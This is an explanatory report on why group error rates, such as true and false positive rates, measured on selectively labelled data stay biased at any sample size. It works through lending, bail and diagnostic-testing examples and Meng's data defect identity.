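# Why group error rates estimated from selectively labelled data stay biased however large the sample

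## Outcomes that are known only for the people who were accepted

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain past decision, such as a loan, release on bail or a diagnostic test. The usual example is a lender, which learns after a year or two which of its borrowers repaid but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have. Suppose the lender wants to check whether a classifier (a rule, usually a statistical model, that sorts applicants into approve and reject) is fair between groups. If it runs the classifier on past borrowers and counts the mistakes in each group, those counts describe only borrowers. The lender means to use the classifier on all applicants, and the borrowers are the ones who were already selected, often for reasons connected with whether they would repay.

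Courts face the same gap. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyses 554,689 cases from New York City. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants before trial, and only those defendants could skip their court date. Similarly, an employer sees the job performance of only the people it hired. In medicine, doctors may recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeds some threshold, such as the 4 ng/ml in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. There is then little information about cancer among the men below the threshold.

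### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

Six symbols cover everything that follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| G | the group a person belongs to | race, sex or age band |
| X | the recorded features | income, existing debts |
| U | information the past decision-maker had but did not record | an impression from an interview |
| D | the past decision (1 means accepted, outcome seen) | the old loan decision |
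| Y | the outcome (1 means favourable) | the person repays |
| Ŷ | the decision of the classifier under review (1 means approve) | the new model's verdict |

U matters most where people made the past decisions. A judge at a bail hearing sees how the defendant behaves and dresses, which the file doesn't record. Notation varies between papers. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses Z for the past decision, while *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses Z for the group. Work on bail and on disease often codes the bad outcome as 1, which swaps the two error rates defined below.

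D and Ŷ are both yes-or-no decisions about the same applicant, but confusing them invalidates the analysis. D was made in the past and determines whose outcome is observed. Ŷ is the classifier's output for a given X and G, and the lender can compute it for any applicant whose features it holds, including people it refused.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what goes wrong when a lender checks the same policy that decided who was accepted, so that Ŷ = D. Outcomes are known only for accepted borrowers, so everyone with a known outcome has Ŷ = 1. Among borrowers known to have repaid, the approval rate is therefore 100% in every group, and the measured gap between groups is exactly zero however harshly the policy treated one of them.

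### Error rates, and why people compare them across groups

In an example with invented figures, one group has 1,000 applicants, and we assume for now that someone knows how each of them would turn out.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier approves (Ŷ = 1) | 450 | 120 |
| Classifier rejects (Ŷ = 0) | 150 | 280 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier approves, here 450 out of 600, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it approves, here 120 out of 400, or 30%. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table, because it covers only people with the same outcome.

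This makes the rates attractive for judging fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two criteria based on them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if its TPR is the same in every group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It satisfies equalized odds if both its TPR and its FPR are the same in every group, which means that Ŷ is independent of G given Y.

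An older criterion, demographic parity, requires only that the classifier approve the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could meet it by approving good borrowers in one group and poor ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched, and that even a perfect predictor fails it when the groups repay at different rates. Comparing error rates avoids both problems.

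The comparison can also reveal a disparity that you would miss by looking only at the rule. Hardt and colleagues examined a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using a cutoff of 620, which is common for prime-rate loans. The cutoff is the same for everyone, but black people who did not default were much less likely to clear it than white or Asian people who did not default, so the rule fails equal opportunity.

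Both criteria depend only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, G and Y. Hardt and colleagues assume that this distribution is known because, with two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, it has only eight parameters, which can be estimated very accurately from a sample. Their credit data suited this assumption better than most. The outcome was a default on any account known to the credit bureau TransUnion, so it could still be observed for someone whom one lender had refused. A lender using only its own loan records sees outcomes only for the borrowers it accepted, so it can estimate the distribution among those borrowers but not among all applicants.

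Hence two versions of each rate. The true rate covers all applicants in the group. The naive rate covers only the labelled sample, meaning the people with D = 1. For the TPR in group g:

- true TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
- naive TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g, D = 1)

The two versions of the FPR are the same expressions with Y = 0. They differ only in the extra condition D = 1, and the definitions don't guarantee that the two rates are equal. Comparing predictions with known outcomes is the standard way to test a classifier, and with selective labels it gives the naive rate, so "naive" here does not mean careless.

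Regulation has started to rely on such figures. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance, so a compliance assessment could be wrong.

### What Y means for someone who was turned down

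The true rate is defined only if Y has a value for rejected applicants too. In the medical case it does, since a man either has prostate cancer or does not, whether or not anyone takes a biopsy. A rejected loan applicant has no loan to repay, so Kallus and Zhou define Y as whether the person would repay the loan if the lender approved it. Valdrighi and colleagues note that one can also treat the outcome as undefined for rejected people. In that case there is no true TPR over all applicants, because rejected people cannot be assigned to a column of the table. The rest of this report uses Kallus and Zhou's definition.

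The outcome Y, whether an applicant would repay if accepted, depends on the terms of the loan. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that automates its approvals but sets interest rates with a separate, older model. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so "accepted" has to mean accepted on the terms the bank would have offered. If those terms were worse for one group, Y includes the effect of that difference.

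### Which people the rates should describe

Someone also has to choose the target population, the people for whom the true error rate is defined. Kallus and Zhou mark membership in this population separately from the past decision. They define fairness relative to a stated population because a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity among approved borrowers but violate it among applicants. Fawkes and colleagues treat the population on which the model will be deployed as the bare minimum.

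Fawkes and colleagues see a case for using a wider population in some settings. A company with a long record of discriminatory hiring may get few applications from women, because those it would have rejected have learned not to apply. The company can then look fair when measured against its own applicants, but may look quite different when measured against everyone who applies for similar jobs. They offer no general rule for choosing the population, and there probably isn't one.

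The true rate here is the rate over all applicants. People who never applied are a harder problem, because the lender made no decision about them and has no features for them. A method that corrects for the lender's choices among applicants does not correct for who applied.

### Three kinds of incomplete data

How much anyone can recover depends on what the file holds for the people with D = 0.

Sometimes only the outcome is missing. The New York bail data, for example, include the charges and criminal record of every defendant, jailed or released, but not what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A lender with similar data can run the classifier on every past applicant. It can then check demographic parity by comparing the share of each group that the classifier approves, and it can compare the features of accepted and rejected applicants. But it cannot sort the rejected applicants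 into the columns of the table, because their outcomes are unknown.

Other datasets have no records at all for people who were not selected. The German credit dataset, a common benchmark in fairness research, contains only profiles of people whose loans were approved. Data on police searches for weapons likewise omit people the police did not search. Goel and colleagues point out that even the estimated share of each group that the classifier approves is then generally wrong, because the denominator leaves out the rejected applicants. Correcting this requires information from outside the dataset. Kallus and Zhou, for instance, use a second sample, drawn from the target population, that does not include outcomes.

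The third possibility is that someone has entered the missing outcomes as negative. This is the easiest to overlook, because the file looks complete. A hospital database may show no diagnosis for a patient who was never tested, and an analyst may read the blank as "healthy". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites earlier work showing that differences in who gets tested can produce systematically biased labels in this field. In lending, the equivalent is a table that counts every refused applicant as a non-payer. An error rate computed from all the rows of such a file is neither the true rate nor the naive one, because the file includes everyone but records some outcomes wrongly.

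If the file also records D, an analyst can delete the invented outcomes and recover a file in which only outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues write their data this way, with a zero for each unobserved outcome, and lose no information because they keep the indicator that marks those cases. Without that indicator, a patient who tested negative looks identical to one who was never tested.

Selection bias is common in the standard fairness benchmarks. Fawkes and colleagues excluded those not tied to a concrete decision and found selection bias in 85% of the rest.

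### A problem that several fields have found

Medical statisticians described this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. Schubert and colleagues trace work on what is now called verification bias from Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 to Begg and Greenes in 1983, who also supplied a correction. The bias arises when only some patients in a study of a diagnostic test go on to the definitive examination. Often doctors choose these patients using the test under study, as when they use PSA to decide whom to biopsy, so D depends directly on Ŷ. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reports that leaving out the unexamined patients usually makes sensitivity (the TPR, with disease coded as 1) too high and specificity (one minus the FPR) too low. If every patient with a positive test is examined and no one else is, measured sensitivity is 100% by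 construction. The same artefact appears when a lender evaluates its past decisions using only the applicants it approved.

Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found verification bias that the researchers had not recognised in 26% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. Another review, of 112 studies in major medical journals, found verification bias in 54%.

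Economists studied this problem in regression. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated the bias from a non-randomly selected sample as a case of omitted variables and proposed simple estimators to remove it. He applied them to women's labour supply, where the data include wages only for women who have jobs. He wanted to correct the coefficients of a behavioural model rather than the error rates of a classifier.

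The name is much more recent. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used it in the title of *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which is about how to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers when the humans' decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The phrase had already appeared in February of that year in the bail paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, which criticizes machine learning analyses for often ignoring the problem.

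Kallus and Zhou extended this point to fairness criteria in 2018. In 2020, Goel and colleagues stated it for group error rates, using causal diagrams to show that the naive rates do not generally approach the true ones however many records the lender collects. They called the result "neither surprising nor technically challenging" but published it because people designing fair algorithms so often ignored its implications.

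## How selection changes a group's error rate

Take one group, and within it only the people who would repay. The classifier approves a share t of them, which is the group's true TPR, and rejects the rest. The past lender made its own choice about the same people. It accepted a fraction a1 of those the classifier approves and a fraction a0 of those the classifier rejects:

- t = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
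- a1 = P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 1, G = g)
- a0 = P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 1, G = g)

Of all the repayers in the group, a share t·a1 therefore enters the labelled sample with the classifier's approval, and a share (1 − t)·a0 enters it with the classifier's rejection. The naive TPR is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

naive TPR = t·a1 / (t·a1 + (1 − t)·a0)

This is Bayes' rule, which here turns the chance of acceptance given the classifier's verdict into the chance of a verdict given acceptance. It becomes simpler in odds. The odds of a rate are the rate divided by one minus the rate, so a rate of 0.75 has odds of 3. Dividing the naive TPR by one minus itself cancels the denominator and leaves

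naive odds = true odds × (a1 / a0)

Among people in one group with the same outcome, a1 is the past acceptance rate of those the classifier approves, and a0 is the past acceptance rate of those it rejects. The factor a1/a0 is called the selection ratio. The same identity holds for the FPR, with the selection ratio computed among people with Y = 0. Goel and colleagues note that the naive rate equals the true one if Ŷ and D are independent given the outcome and the group, in which case a1 = a0.

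The level of acceptance doesn't affect the naive TPR if the selection ratio stays the same. A lender that accepted 80% of one kind of repayer and 40% of the other produces the same naive TPR as one that accepted 8% and 4%, because both have a selection ratio of 2. So a strict lender leaves less data than a lenient one, but the data isn't necessarily more biased.

### Two groups with the same true rates

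Suppose two groups, A and B, have 20,000 applicants each, and half of each group would repay. One recorded feature takes the values "high" and "low", and the classifier approves everyone with a high value. In each group, it approves 6,000 of the 10,000 repayers and 2,000 of the 10,000 non-repayers. The true TPR is therefore 0.60 and the true FPR 0.20 in both groups, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly.

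The past lender used the same feature but treated the groups differently. It accepted 80% of high applicants and 40% of low ones in group A, compared with 60% and 10% in group B.

| | Repayers accepted | Non-repayers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high (classifier approves) | 4,800 of 6,000 | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| Group A, low (classifier rejects) | 1,600 of 4,000 | 3,200 of 8,000 |
| **Group A, naive rate** | TPR 4,800/6,400 = 0.75 | FPR 1,600/4,800 = 0.33 |
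| Group B, high (classifier approves) | 3,600 of 6,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 |
| Group B, low (classifier rejects) | 400 of 4,000 | 800 of 8,000 |
| **Group B, naive rate** | TPR 3,600/4,000 = 0.90 | FPR 1,200/2,000 = 0.60 |

The identity gives the same numbers faster. The selection ratio is 80/40 = 2 in group A and 60/10 = 6 in group B. Multiplying by these ratios turns true TPR odds of 1.5 into 3 in group A and 9 in group B, and true FPR odds of 0.25 into 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B.

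The past lender was harsher to group B, accepting 30% of its applicants against 56% in group A, and was harshest to B's low applicants, the people this classifier rejects. Few of them appear in the data on past borrowers, so the classifier seems to reject hardly anyone in group B who would have repaid. Someone who checked it on those data would find a 15-point gap in TPR and a 27-point gap in FPR, and would conclude that it favours group B. A classifier can thus appear to favour a group because past lending was harsh to that group. None of this comes from sampling error, since the table uses exact shares of the whole population.

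### Which way the bias goes, and how far

A selection ratio above 1 raises the naive rate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Kallus and Zhou describe the direction of the bias by which repayers are missing from the data. The true TPR is higher than the naive TPR if the repayers whom the classifier gets right were less likely to appear in the data than those it gets wrong.

In diagnostic testing the ratio is usually above 1, because doctors send patients with a positive test for the definitive examination more often than patients with a negative one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer screening programme as an example. Imaging finds abnormalities in 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in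 5. Among biopsied patients alone, sensitivity (the TPR) is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%, so the FPR is 42%.

If the decision to biopsy depended only on the image, the selection ratio is 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5, for both sick and healthy patients. Dividing the naive odds by 7.5 gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, matching the paper's corrected figures. So the test is moderately sensitive and very specific, the reverse of how it first looked. Selection raised both the TPR and the FPR because the ratio is above 1 in both groups, which is why *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* can report a usual direction of bias for each.

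That pattern depends on who gets tested. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that knew each patient's exact risk. Its true sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75. They then hid outcomes in different ways:

| Who was more likely to have a known outcome | Naive sensitivity | Naive specificity |
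|---|---|---|
| Nobody (chosen at random) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Patients close to the model's cutoff | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Patients far from the cutoff | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Patients with Y = 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Patients with Y = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second row the model looks worse on both measures. The positives it misses lie mostly near the cutoff, where outcomes are well recorded, while many of those it catches lie far from it. The selection ratio among positives is therefore below 1, at about 0.57 as implied by the reported sensitivities. Among negatives, the wrongly flagged patients lie near the cutoff, so the ratio is above 1 and the FPR rises. A single group's two selection ratios can thus fall on opposite sides of 1. In the running example they coincide only because the lender and the classifier used the same feature.

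In the last two rows, sensitivity and specificity come out right even though selection depends directly on the outcome. Each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome, and their chance of being recorded did not depend on the model's prediction. Corbin and colleagues found that this kind of selection instead spoils calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

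How far a rate can move depends on the selection ratio and on where the rate started. Writing r for the selection ratio, the bias is

naive rate − true rate = t(1 − t)(r − 1) / (t·r + 1 − t)

The bias is zero when t is 0 or 1, so a classifier that approves every repayer has a correct naive TPR as long as some repayers were accepted. For r above 1, the bias is largest at t = 1/(1 + √r), where it equals (√r − 1)/(√r + 1). A ratio of 2 can therefore raise a rate by at most about 17 points, and a ratio of 6 by at most about 42. Group B's FPR rose by 40 points, from 0.20 to 0.60, which is close to the limit for a ratio of 6.

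The derivation also holds when Ŷ is not a classifier's decision. Schubert and colleagues apply the same identity to forms of heart disease that leave no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors seldom order an invasive test for someone with a normal-looking ECG unless something else, such as symptoms, worries them. The hidden disease is therefore much more common among tested patients with normal-looking ECGs than in the population. In the paper's simulation of fully targeted testing, the stated probabilities imply that the odds of hidden disease rise about sixfold among tested patients with the most normal ECGs and not at all among those with the most abnormal ones. A model trained on tested patients can then learn to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

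Something like this seems to happen with real patients. Three models trained on patients who had undergone the invasive test had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison isn't clean, because the outcome had to be a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and major cardiac events within 30 days for untested patients. But scores below 0.5 are hard to explain by a noisy outcome measure, which would normally pull them towards 0.5 and not past it.

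### Comparing two groups

Fairness checks compare rates between groups, so biases of the same size might be expected to cancel. Whether they do depends on the selection ratios. Writing the identity once for each group and dividing one by the other gives

naive odds ratio = true odds ratio × (selection ratio of B / selection ratio of A)

In the running example, the true odds ratio between the groups is 1 for both the TPR and the FPR, but the naive odds ratio is 6/2 = 3 for each.

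Epidemiologists have long used this rule to correct comparisons between treatments. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people with chronic lung disease hospitalised with COVID-19, comparing deaths among users of two kinds of inhaler, only one of which contained a corticosteroid. The odds ratio of death was 1.07, but this left out some severely ill people who never reached a hospital. Death records covered those who died outside hospital, but nobody had counted those who recovered there, so the researchers had to assume various death rates for this group.

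When they assumed that the odds of death outside hospital were double those inside for the corticosteroid group only, the corrected odds ratio was 1.28. Halving those odds instead gave 0.81. Doubling them in both groups gave 1.08, almost the figure they had started from. Selection in that last scenario was heavily skewed, but in nearly the same way on both sides, and the comparison survived. (With 240 patients in hospital, the confidence intervals were wide enough to include no effect in every scenario.)

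Equal selection ratios preserve the odds ratio between the groups. If the true rates are equal, the naive rates are too, so a test for exact parity gives the right answer. But people usually report fairness gaps in percentage points, and selection can change those. Suppose both groups have a selection ratio of 6 and a classifier's true TPRs are 0.60 and 0.80. The naive TPRs are 0.90 and 0.96, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. For a second classifier with true TPRs of 0.05 and 0.10, the naive TPRs are 0.24 and 0.40, so the gap grows from 5 points to 16. A rule that tolerates gaps up to a fixed number of points could pass the first classifier and fail the second, though the first has a true gap four times as large.

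Unequal ratios can also hide a gap completely. With the running example's ratios of 2 and 6, a classifier that approves 60% of the repayers in group A but only a third of those in group B has a naive TPR of 0.75 in both groups.

### Files that count unseen outcomes as negative

So far the check has left out people with unknown outcomes, but many datasets record them as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes this as a common practice in clinical machine learning. For example, many models that predict sepsis are trained on labels from laboratory tests, with untested patients labelled as not having sepsis. One reason for this practice is that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to such patients, who can be a small minority.

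Chang and Wiens (2024) write the rule as a product in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. In the notation used here, the recorded outcome is Y × D, which is zero whenever D = 0. In their medical setting Y = 1 means illness, but the arithmetic is the same for loans.

The naive TPR does not change. Only accepted repayers can have a recorded outcome of 1, so the figures remain 0.75 for group A and 0.90 for group B. The FPR does change, because its column now contains every refused applicant:

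| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True non-repayers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused repayers, recorded as non-payers | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Total recorded as non-payers | 13,600 | 16,000 |
| Of these, approved by the classifier | 2,000 + 1,200 = 3,200 | 2,000 + 2,400 = 4,400 |
| Measured FPR | 0.235 | 0.275 |

These FPRs are much closer to the true value of 0.20 than the naive 0.33 and 0.60, and the gap between the groups has fallen from 27 points to 4. This improvement is partly luck. The column now includes all the true non-repayers, which helps, but it also includes thousands of people who would have repaid. The measured FPR is therefore an average of the true FPR and the classifier's approval rate among refused repayers, weighted by the numbers of true non-repayers and refused repayers. That approval rate is a third in group A and 40% in group B.

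When the classifier approves a good applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, the approval counts as a false positive in the file. A classifier that improves on the lender's old policy by finding more of these applicants therefore looks worse on this measure. There are 1,200 such false positives in group A and 2,400 in group B, where the lender refused more good applicants.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens mainly studied how such labels affect model training. They call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and a difference that remains between patients at equal risk "undertesting". They show that if two groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk given those features, training on the distorted labels produces no gap in true performance between them. Groups A and B meet that condition, and the classifier does treat them equally. But measuring it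 on the same file still shows a TPR gap of 15 points and an FPR gap of 4, so the labels can create a disparity in the audit even where they caused none in the model.

### Checking a policy on its own decisions

A classifier under review often resembles the policy that produced the data, because lenders change their rules gradually or train new models on old approvals. Suppose a lender tightens its policy, so the new classifier approves only people the old policy would also have accepted. Then a1 = 1, and the selection ratio is 1/a0. If the old policy accepted 30% of the repayers whom the new one rejects, the ratio is about 3.3, and a true TPR of 0.60 would be estimated as about 0.83.

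Measures of ranking move the other way. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, simulated two models that score embryos for fertility treatment, where a clinic learns the outcome only for embryos it transfers. Both models had an AUC of 0.76 over all embryos. When the first model chose which embryos to transfer, its AUC on the transferred embryos fell to 0.59, because the selection had already used most of its ability to separate good embryos from bad. The second model's AUC on the same embryos was 0.74 when its scores were weakly correlated with the first's, and 0.61 when the correlation was 0.95. Studies that compare a new model with embryologists on embryos the embryologists picked therefore favour the new model, and Kragh and Karstoft list several such studies that don't mention the bias.

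Selection can also bias a model's measured performance after a hospital adopts it. Corbin and colleagues simulated models that advise doctors against ordering blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the remaining tests are those with results that are harder for the models to predict. AUC measured on those tests understated the models' actual performance by up to 20%. They warn that a gap this large could lead a hospital to withdraw a tool that works.

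Loosening a policy causes a different problem. If the new classifier approves everyone the old policy accepted and others too, nobody it rejects has a known outcome, so a0 = 0. The naive TPR is then t·a1/(t·a1), which is 1 whatever the value of t, and the naive FPR is 1 for the same reason. If the selection ratio is finite and known, the true rate can be calculated from the naive one, but here it can't be because t cancels out.

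American police studies of drugged driving came close to this. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that prosecutors cite for the accuracy of officers trained to recognise drug impairment. In two of the three studies, laboratories tested blood or urine almost only when the officer had judged the driver to be on drugs. One of these, from 1986, reported that officers were right in 94% of the cases where they judged drugs to be present. They had made that judgement about all 173 drivers in the sample, and 162 of the drivers had drugs in their blood. The naive TPR is therefore 162/162 and the naive FPR is 11/11. Kane points out that if officers had judged these same drivers by tossing a coin, on average 94% of their positive verdicts would also have been right.

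In the limiting case, a policy is checked on its own decisions (Ŷ = D), and Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured TPR gap is then always zero. The measured FPR gap is also always zero, so the policy passes checks for both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

The past lender in the running example would pass, because measured on its own borrowers, its TPR and FPR are both 1 in each group, and both gaps between the groups are 0. But it accepted only 6,400 of the 10,000 repayers in group A and 4,000 of the 10,000 in group B, so its true TPRs are 0.64 and 0.40. Its true FPRs are 0.48 and 0.20.

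Valdrighi and colleagues considered two other comparisons, and selection distorts both. The share of applicants who would repay is 50% in both groups, but among accepted applicants it is 57% in A and 67% in B. Accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, is 58% in A and 60% in B. Among accepted applicants it equals the repayment share, so a gap of 2 points appears as one of almost 10. The naive gap in these two measures can at least differ from zero, but a naive gap of zero doesn't imply that the true gap is zero. An algorithm that minimises the naive gap in repayment could reach zero by accepting a similar mix of good and bad risks from each group, however much the groups of applicants differed.

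## Why a larger sample does not help

The naive TPR of 0.75 for group A came from exact counts over 20,000 applicants. A real check uses whatever records the lender happens to have, so its estimate also varies by chance. The error then has two parts:

estimate − true rate = (estimate − naive rate) + (naive rate − true rate)

The first bracket is sampling error. It depends on which accepted borrowers are in the file, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled repayers. The second bracket is the bias, which for group A is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 whatever n is.

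By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from a population approaches the population's average. Here the draws come from the repayers whom the past lender accepted, and the classifier approves 75% of those, so the measured TPR approaches 0.75. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows without limit. The measured TPR is therefore a consistent estimator of the rate among accepted repayers, but not of the rate among all repayers.

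Schubert and colleagues removed sampling error from their heart disease simulation by calculating risk scores from the known probabilities instead of fitting a model to sampled patients. Under strongly targeted testing, the scores were still misleading for untested patients.

### Intervals that close in on the wrong number

When the file holds n labelled repayers from each group, a 95% confidence interval for group A's TPR is centred near 0.75 and has a half-width of about 0.85/√n. The table shows a typical interval, the chance that such an interval contains the true TPR of 0.60, and the chance that a standard test at the 5% level finds a TPR gap between groups A and B.

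| n | Typical interval | Chance it contains 0.60 | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.58 to 0.92 | about 60% | about 30% |
| 100 | 0.67 to 0.83 | about 10% | about 80% |
| 400 | 0.71 to 0.79 | a few in a million | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.742 to 0.758 | practically zero | practically 100% |

With 25 repayers, the interval is wide enough that it happens to include the true value, 0.60. As n grows, the interval narrows around 0.75 and excludes 0.60. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calculates that a 95% interval still contains the true value at least half the time while the bias is below two standard errors, and almost never once the bias exceeds five. For group A, the bias reaches two standard errors at about 33 labelled repayers and five at about 208. A small sample therefore gives some protection, because its wide interval shows that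 the estimate is imprecise.

The last column is worse for a fairness check. Groups A and B have the same true TPR, so a test at the 5% level should find a gap about one time in twenty. But the test compares the naive rates, which are 0.75 and 0.90. With all 6,400 and 4,000 labelled repayers from the example, the false gap is about 21 standard errors wide. Anyone looking at that result would correctly rule out chance, but the gap comes from the selective labelling.

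Simulations give errors of a similar size. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, generated datasets of 25,000 records and selectively labelled either half or a tenth of them. Under the strongest selection, the average error in the measured gap between groups reached 0.25 to 0.4, depending on the measure. They warn that such an error can make an unfair model look fair or a fair model look unfair.

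Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, puts both parts on one scale. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, which for group A is

0.0225 + 0.1875/n

Squared bias and variance are equal at about 8 labelled repayers. Squared bias makes up three quarters of their sum at 25 repayers and almost all of it at 6,400. An estimate from m repayers drawn at random from everyone in group A who would repay has no bias, and its variance of 0.24/m falls to the squared bias, 0.0225, when m = 10.7. So an estimate from an unlimited number of selectively labelled repayers is about as accurate as one from 11 repayers labelled at random. The equivalent random sample is fewer than 3 repayers for group B's TPR, where the bias is 0.30, and a single non-repayer for group B's FPR.

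### Checks that reuse the same borrowers

Held-out test sets and cross-validation do not remove the bias. To hold out a test set, an analyst splits the labelled records at random, trains the model on one part and measures its performance on the other. This can reveal overfitting, but both parts contain only accepted borrowers, so the held-out TPR for group A also approaches 0.75. Cross-validation repeats the split several times and averages the results, so its estimate approaches the same value.

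The bootstrap estimates how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another by resampling the existing file with replacement. For group A, the resampled rates cluster around the measured rate of about 0.75. How closely they agree indicates how precise the estimate is, but an analyst could easily mistake this agreement for a sign of accuracy.

Pooling more years of lending under the same policy narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias. Pooling lenders can increase the bias. Suppose a second lender had as many group A applicants as the first, of the same kind, and accepted 60% of the high ones and 10% of the low ones, while the first accepted 80% and 40%. Together they accepted 70% and 25%, a selection ratio of 2.8, which gives a pooled naive TPR of 0.81 and raises the bias from 15 points to 21. Adding a lender that favoured the people the first one refused would lower the estimate,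 but the analyst would have to know that about its policy, and similar lenders tend to refuse similar people.

Unlabelled records can also make an audit more precise. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one by predicting the missing outcomes, and cut the variance by about half in two medical audits. Their proof of consistency assumes that the labelled cases are a uniform random sample, which a lender's selectively labelled cases are not. Gao and Gronsbell criticise an earlier method because it can produce biased but very precise estimates when its modelling assumptions fail.

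### Meng's identity

Meng derived a general formula for the error of a sample average, whatever process produced the sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. Across the population, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

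The derivation starts from the fact that the average among sampled people minus the average among everyone equals the covariance between being sampled and the measured quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no indicator such as "in the sample" is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting gives the formula. This requires no assumption about how people got into the sample, but their recorded values must be correct.

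For group A, the population is the 10,000 repayers, D = 1 means a repayer is in the sample, and Ŷ is the measured quantity, so its average is the TPR. The lender accepted 6,400 of the repayers, so f = 0.64 and the middle term is 0.75. The standard deviation of Ŷ is 0.49 and ρ is 0.41. The product of the three terms is 0.15, the bias found earlier. The correlation is zero exactly when the selection ratio is 1.

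Sample size affects the error only as a share of the population. A lender ten times as large, with the same policy and the same kind of applicants, has ten times the labelled repayers but the same f, ρ and σ, so it makes the same error. Under random labelling, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√(N − 1) in a population of N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 repayers. Large random samples are accurate because ρ shrinks as N grows, but ρ stays at 0.41 under the selective policy.

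Raising f does help, because it leaves fewer people out. If the lender had accepted 95% of group A's repayers, the naive TPR would have been at most 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, even if the classifier rejected every repayer the lender refused.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly sampled people who would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately f/((1 − f)ρ²), which is again 10.7 for group A. Survey statisticians have an older measure with the same name, which Kish introduced in 1965. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's measure accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but ignores selection bias, so a large value from standard software is not evidence that the selection bias is small.

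Election polls show how large these quantities are in practice, because they can be checked against the vote count. Meng estimated very roughly that all the polls before the 2016 US presidential election together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million responses. With a ρ of −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, a figure in line with a large survey that year, those responses estimated his support about as accurately as a simple random sample of 400. At a response rate of 1%, a correlation this small means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, against 1.05% of everyone else. The selection ratio is therefore about 0.9, much closer to 1 than the ratios of 2 and 6 in the lending example.

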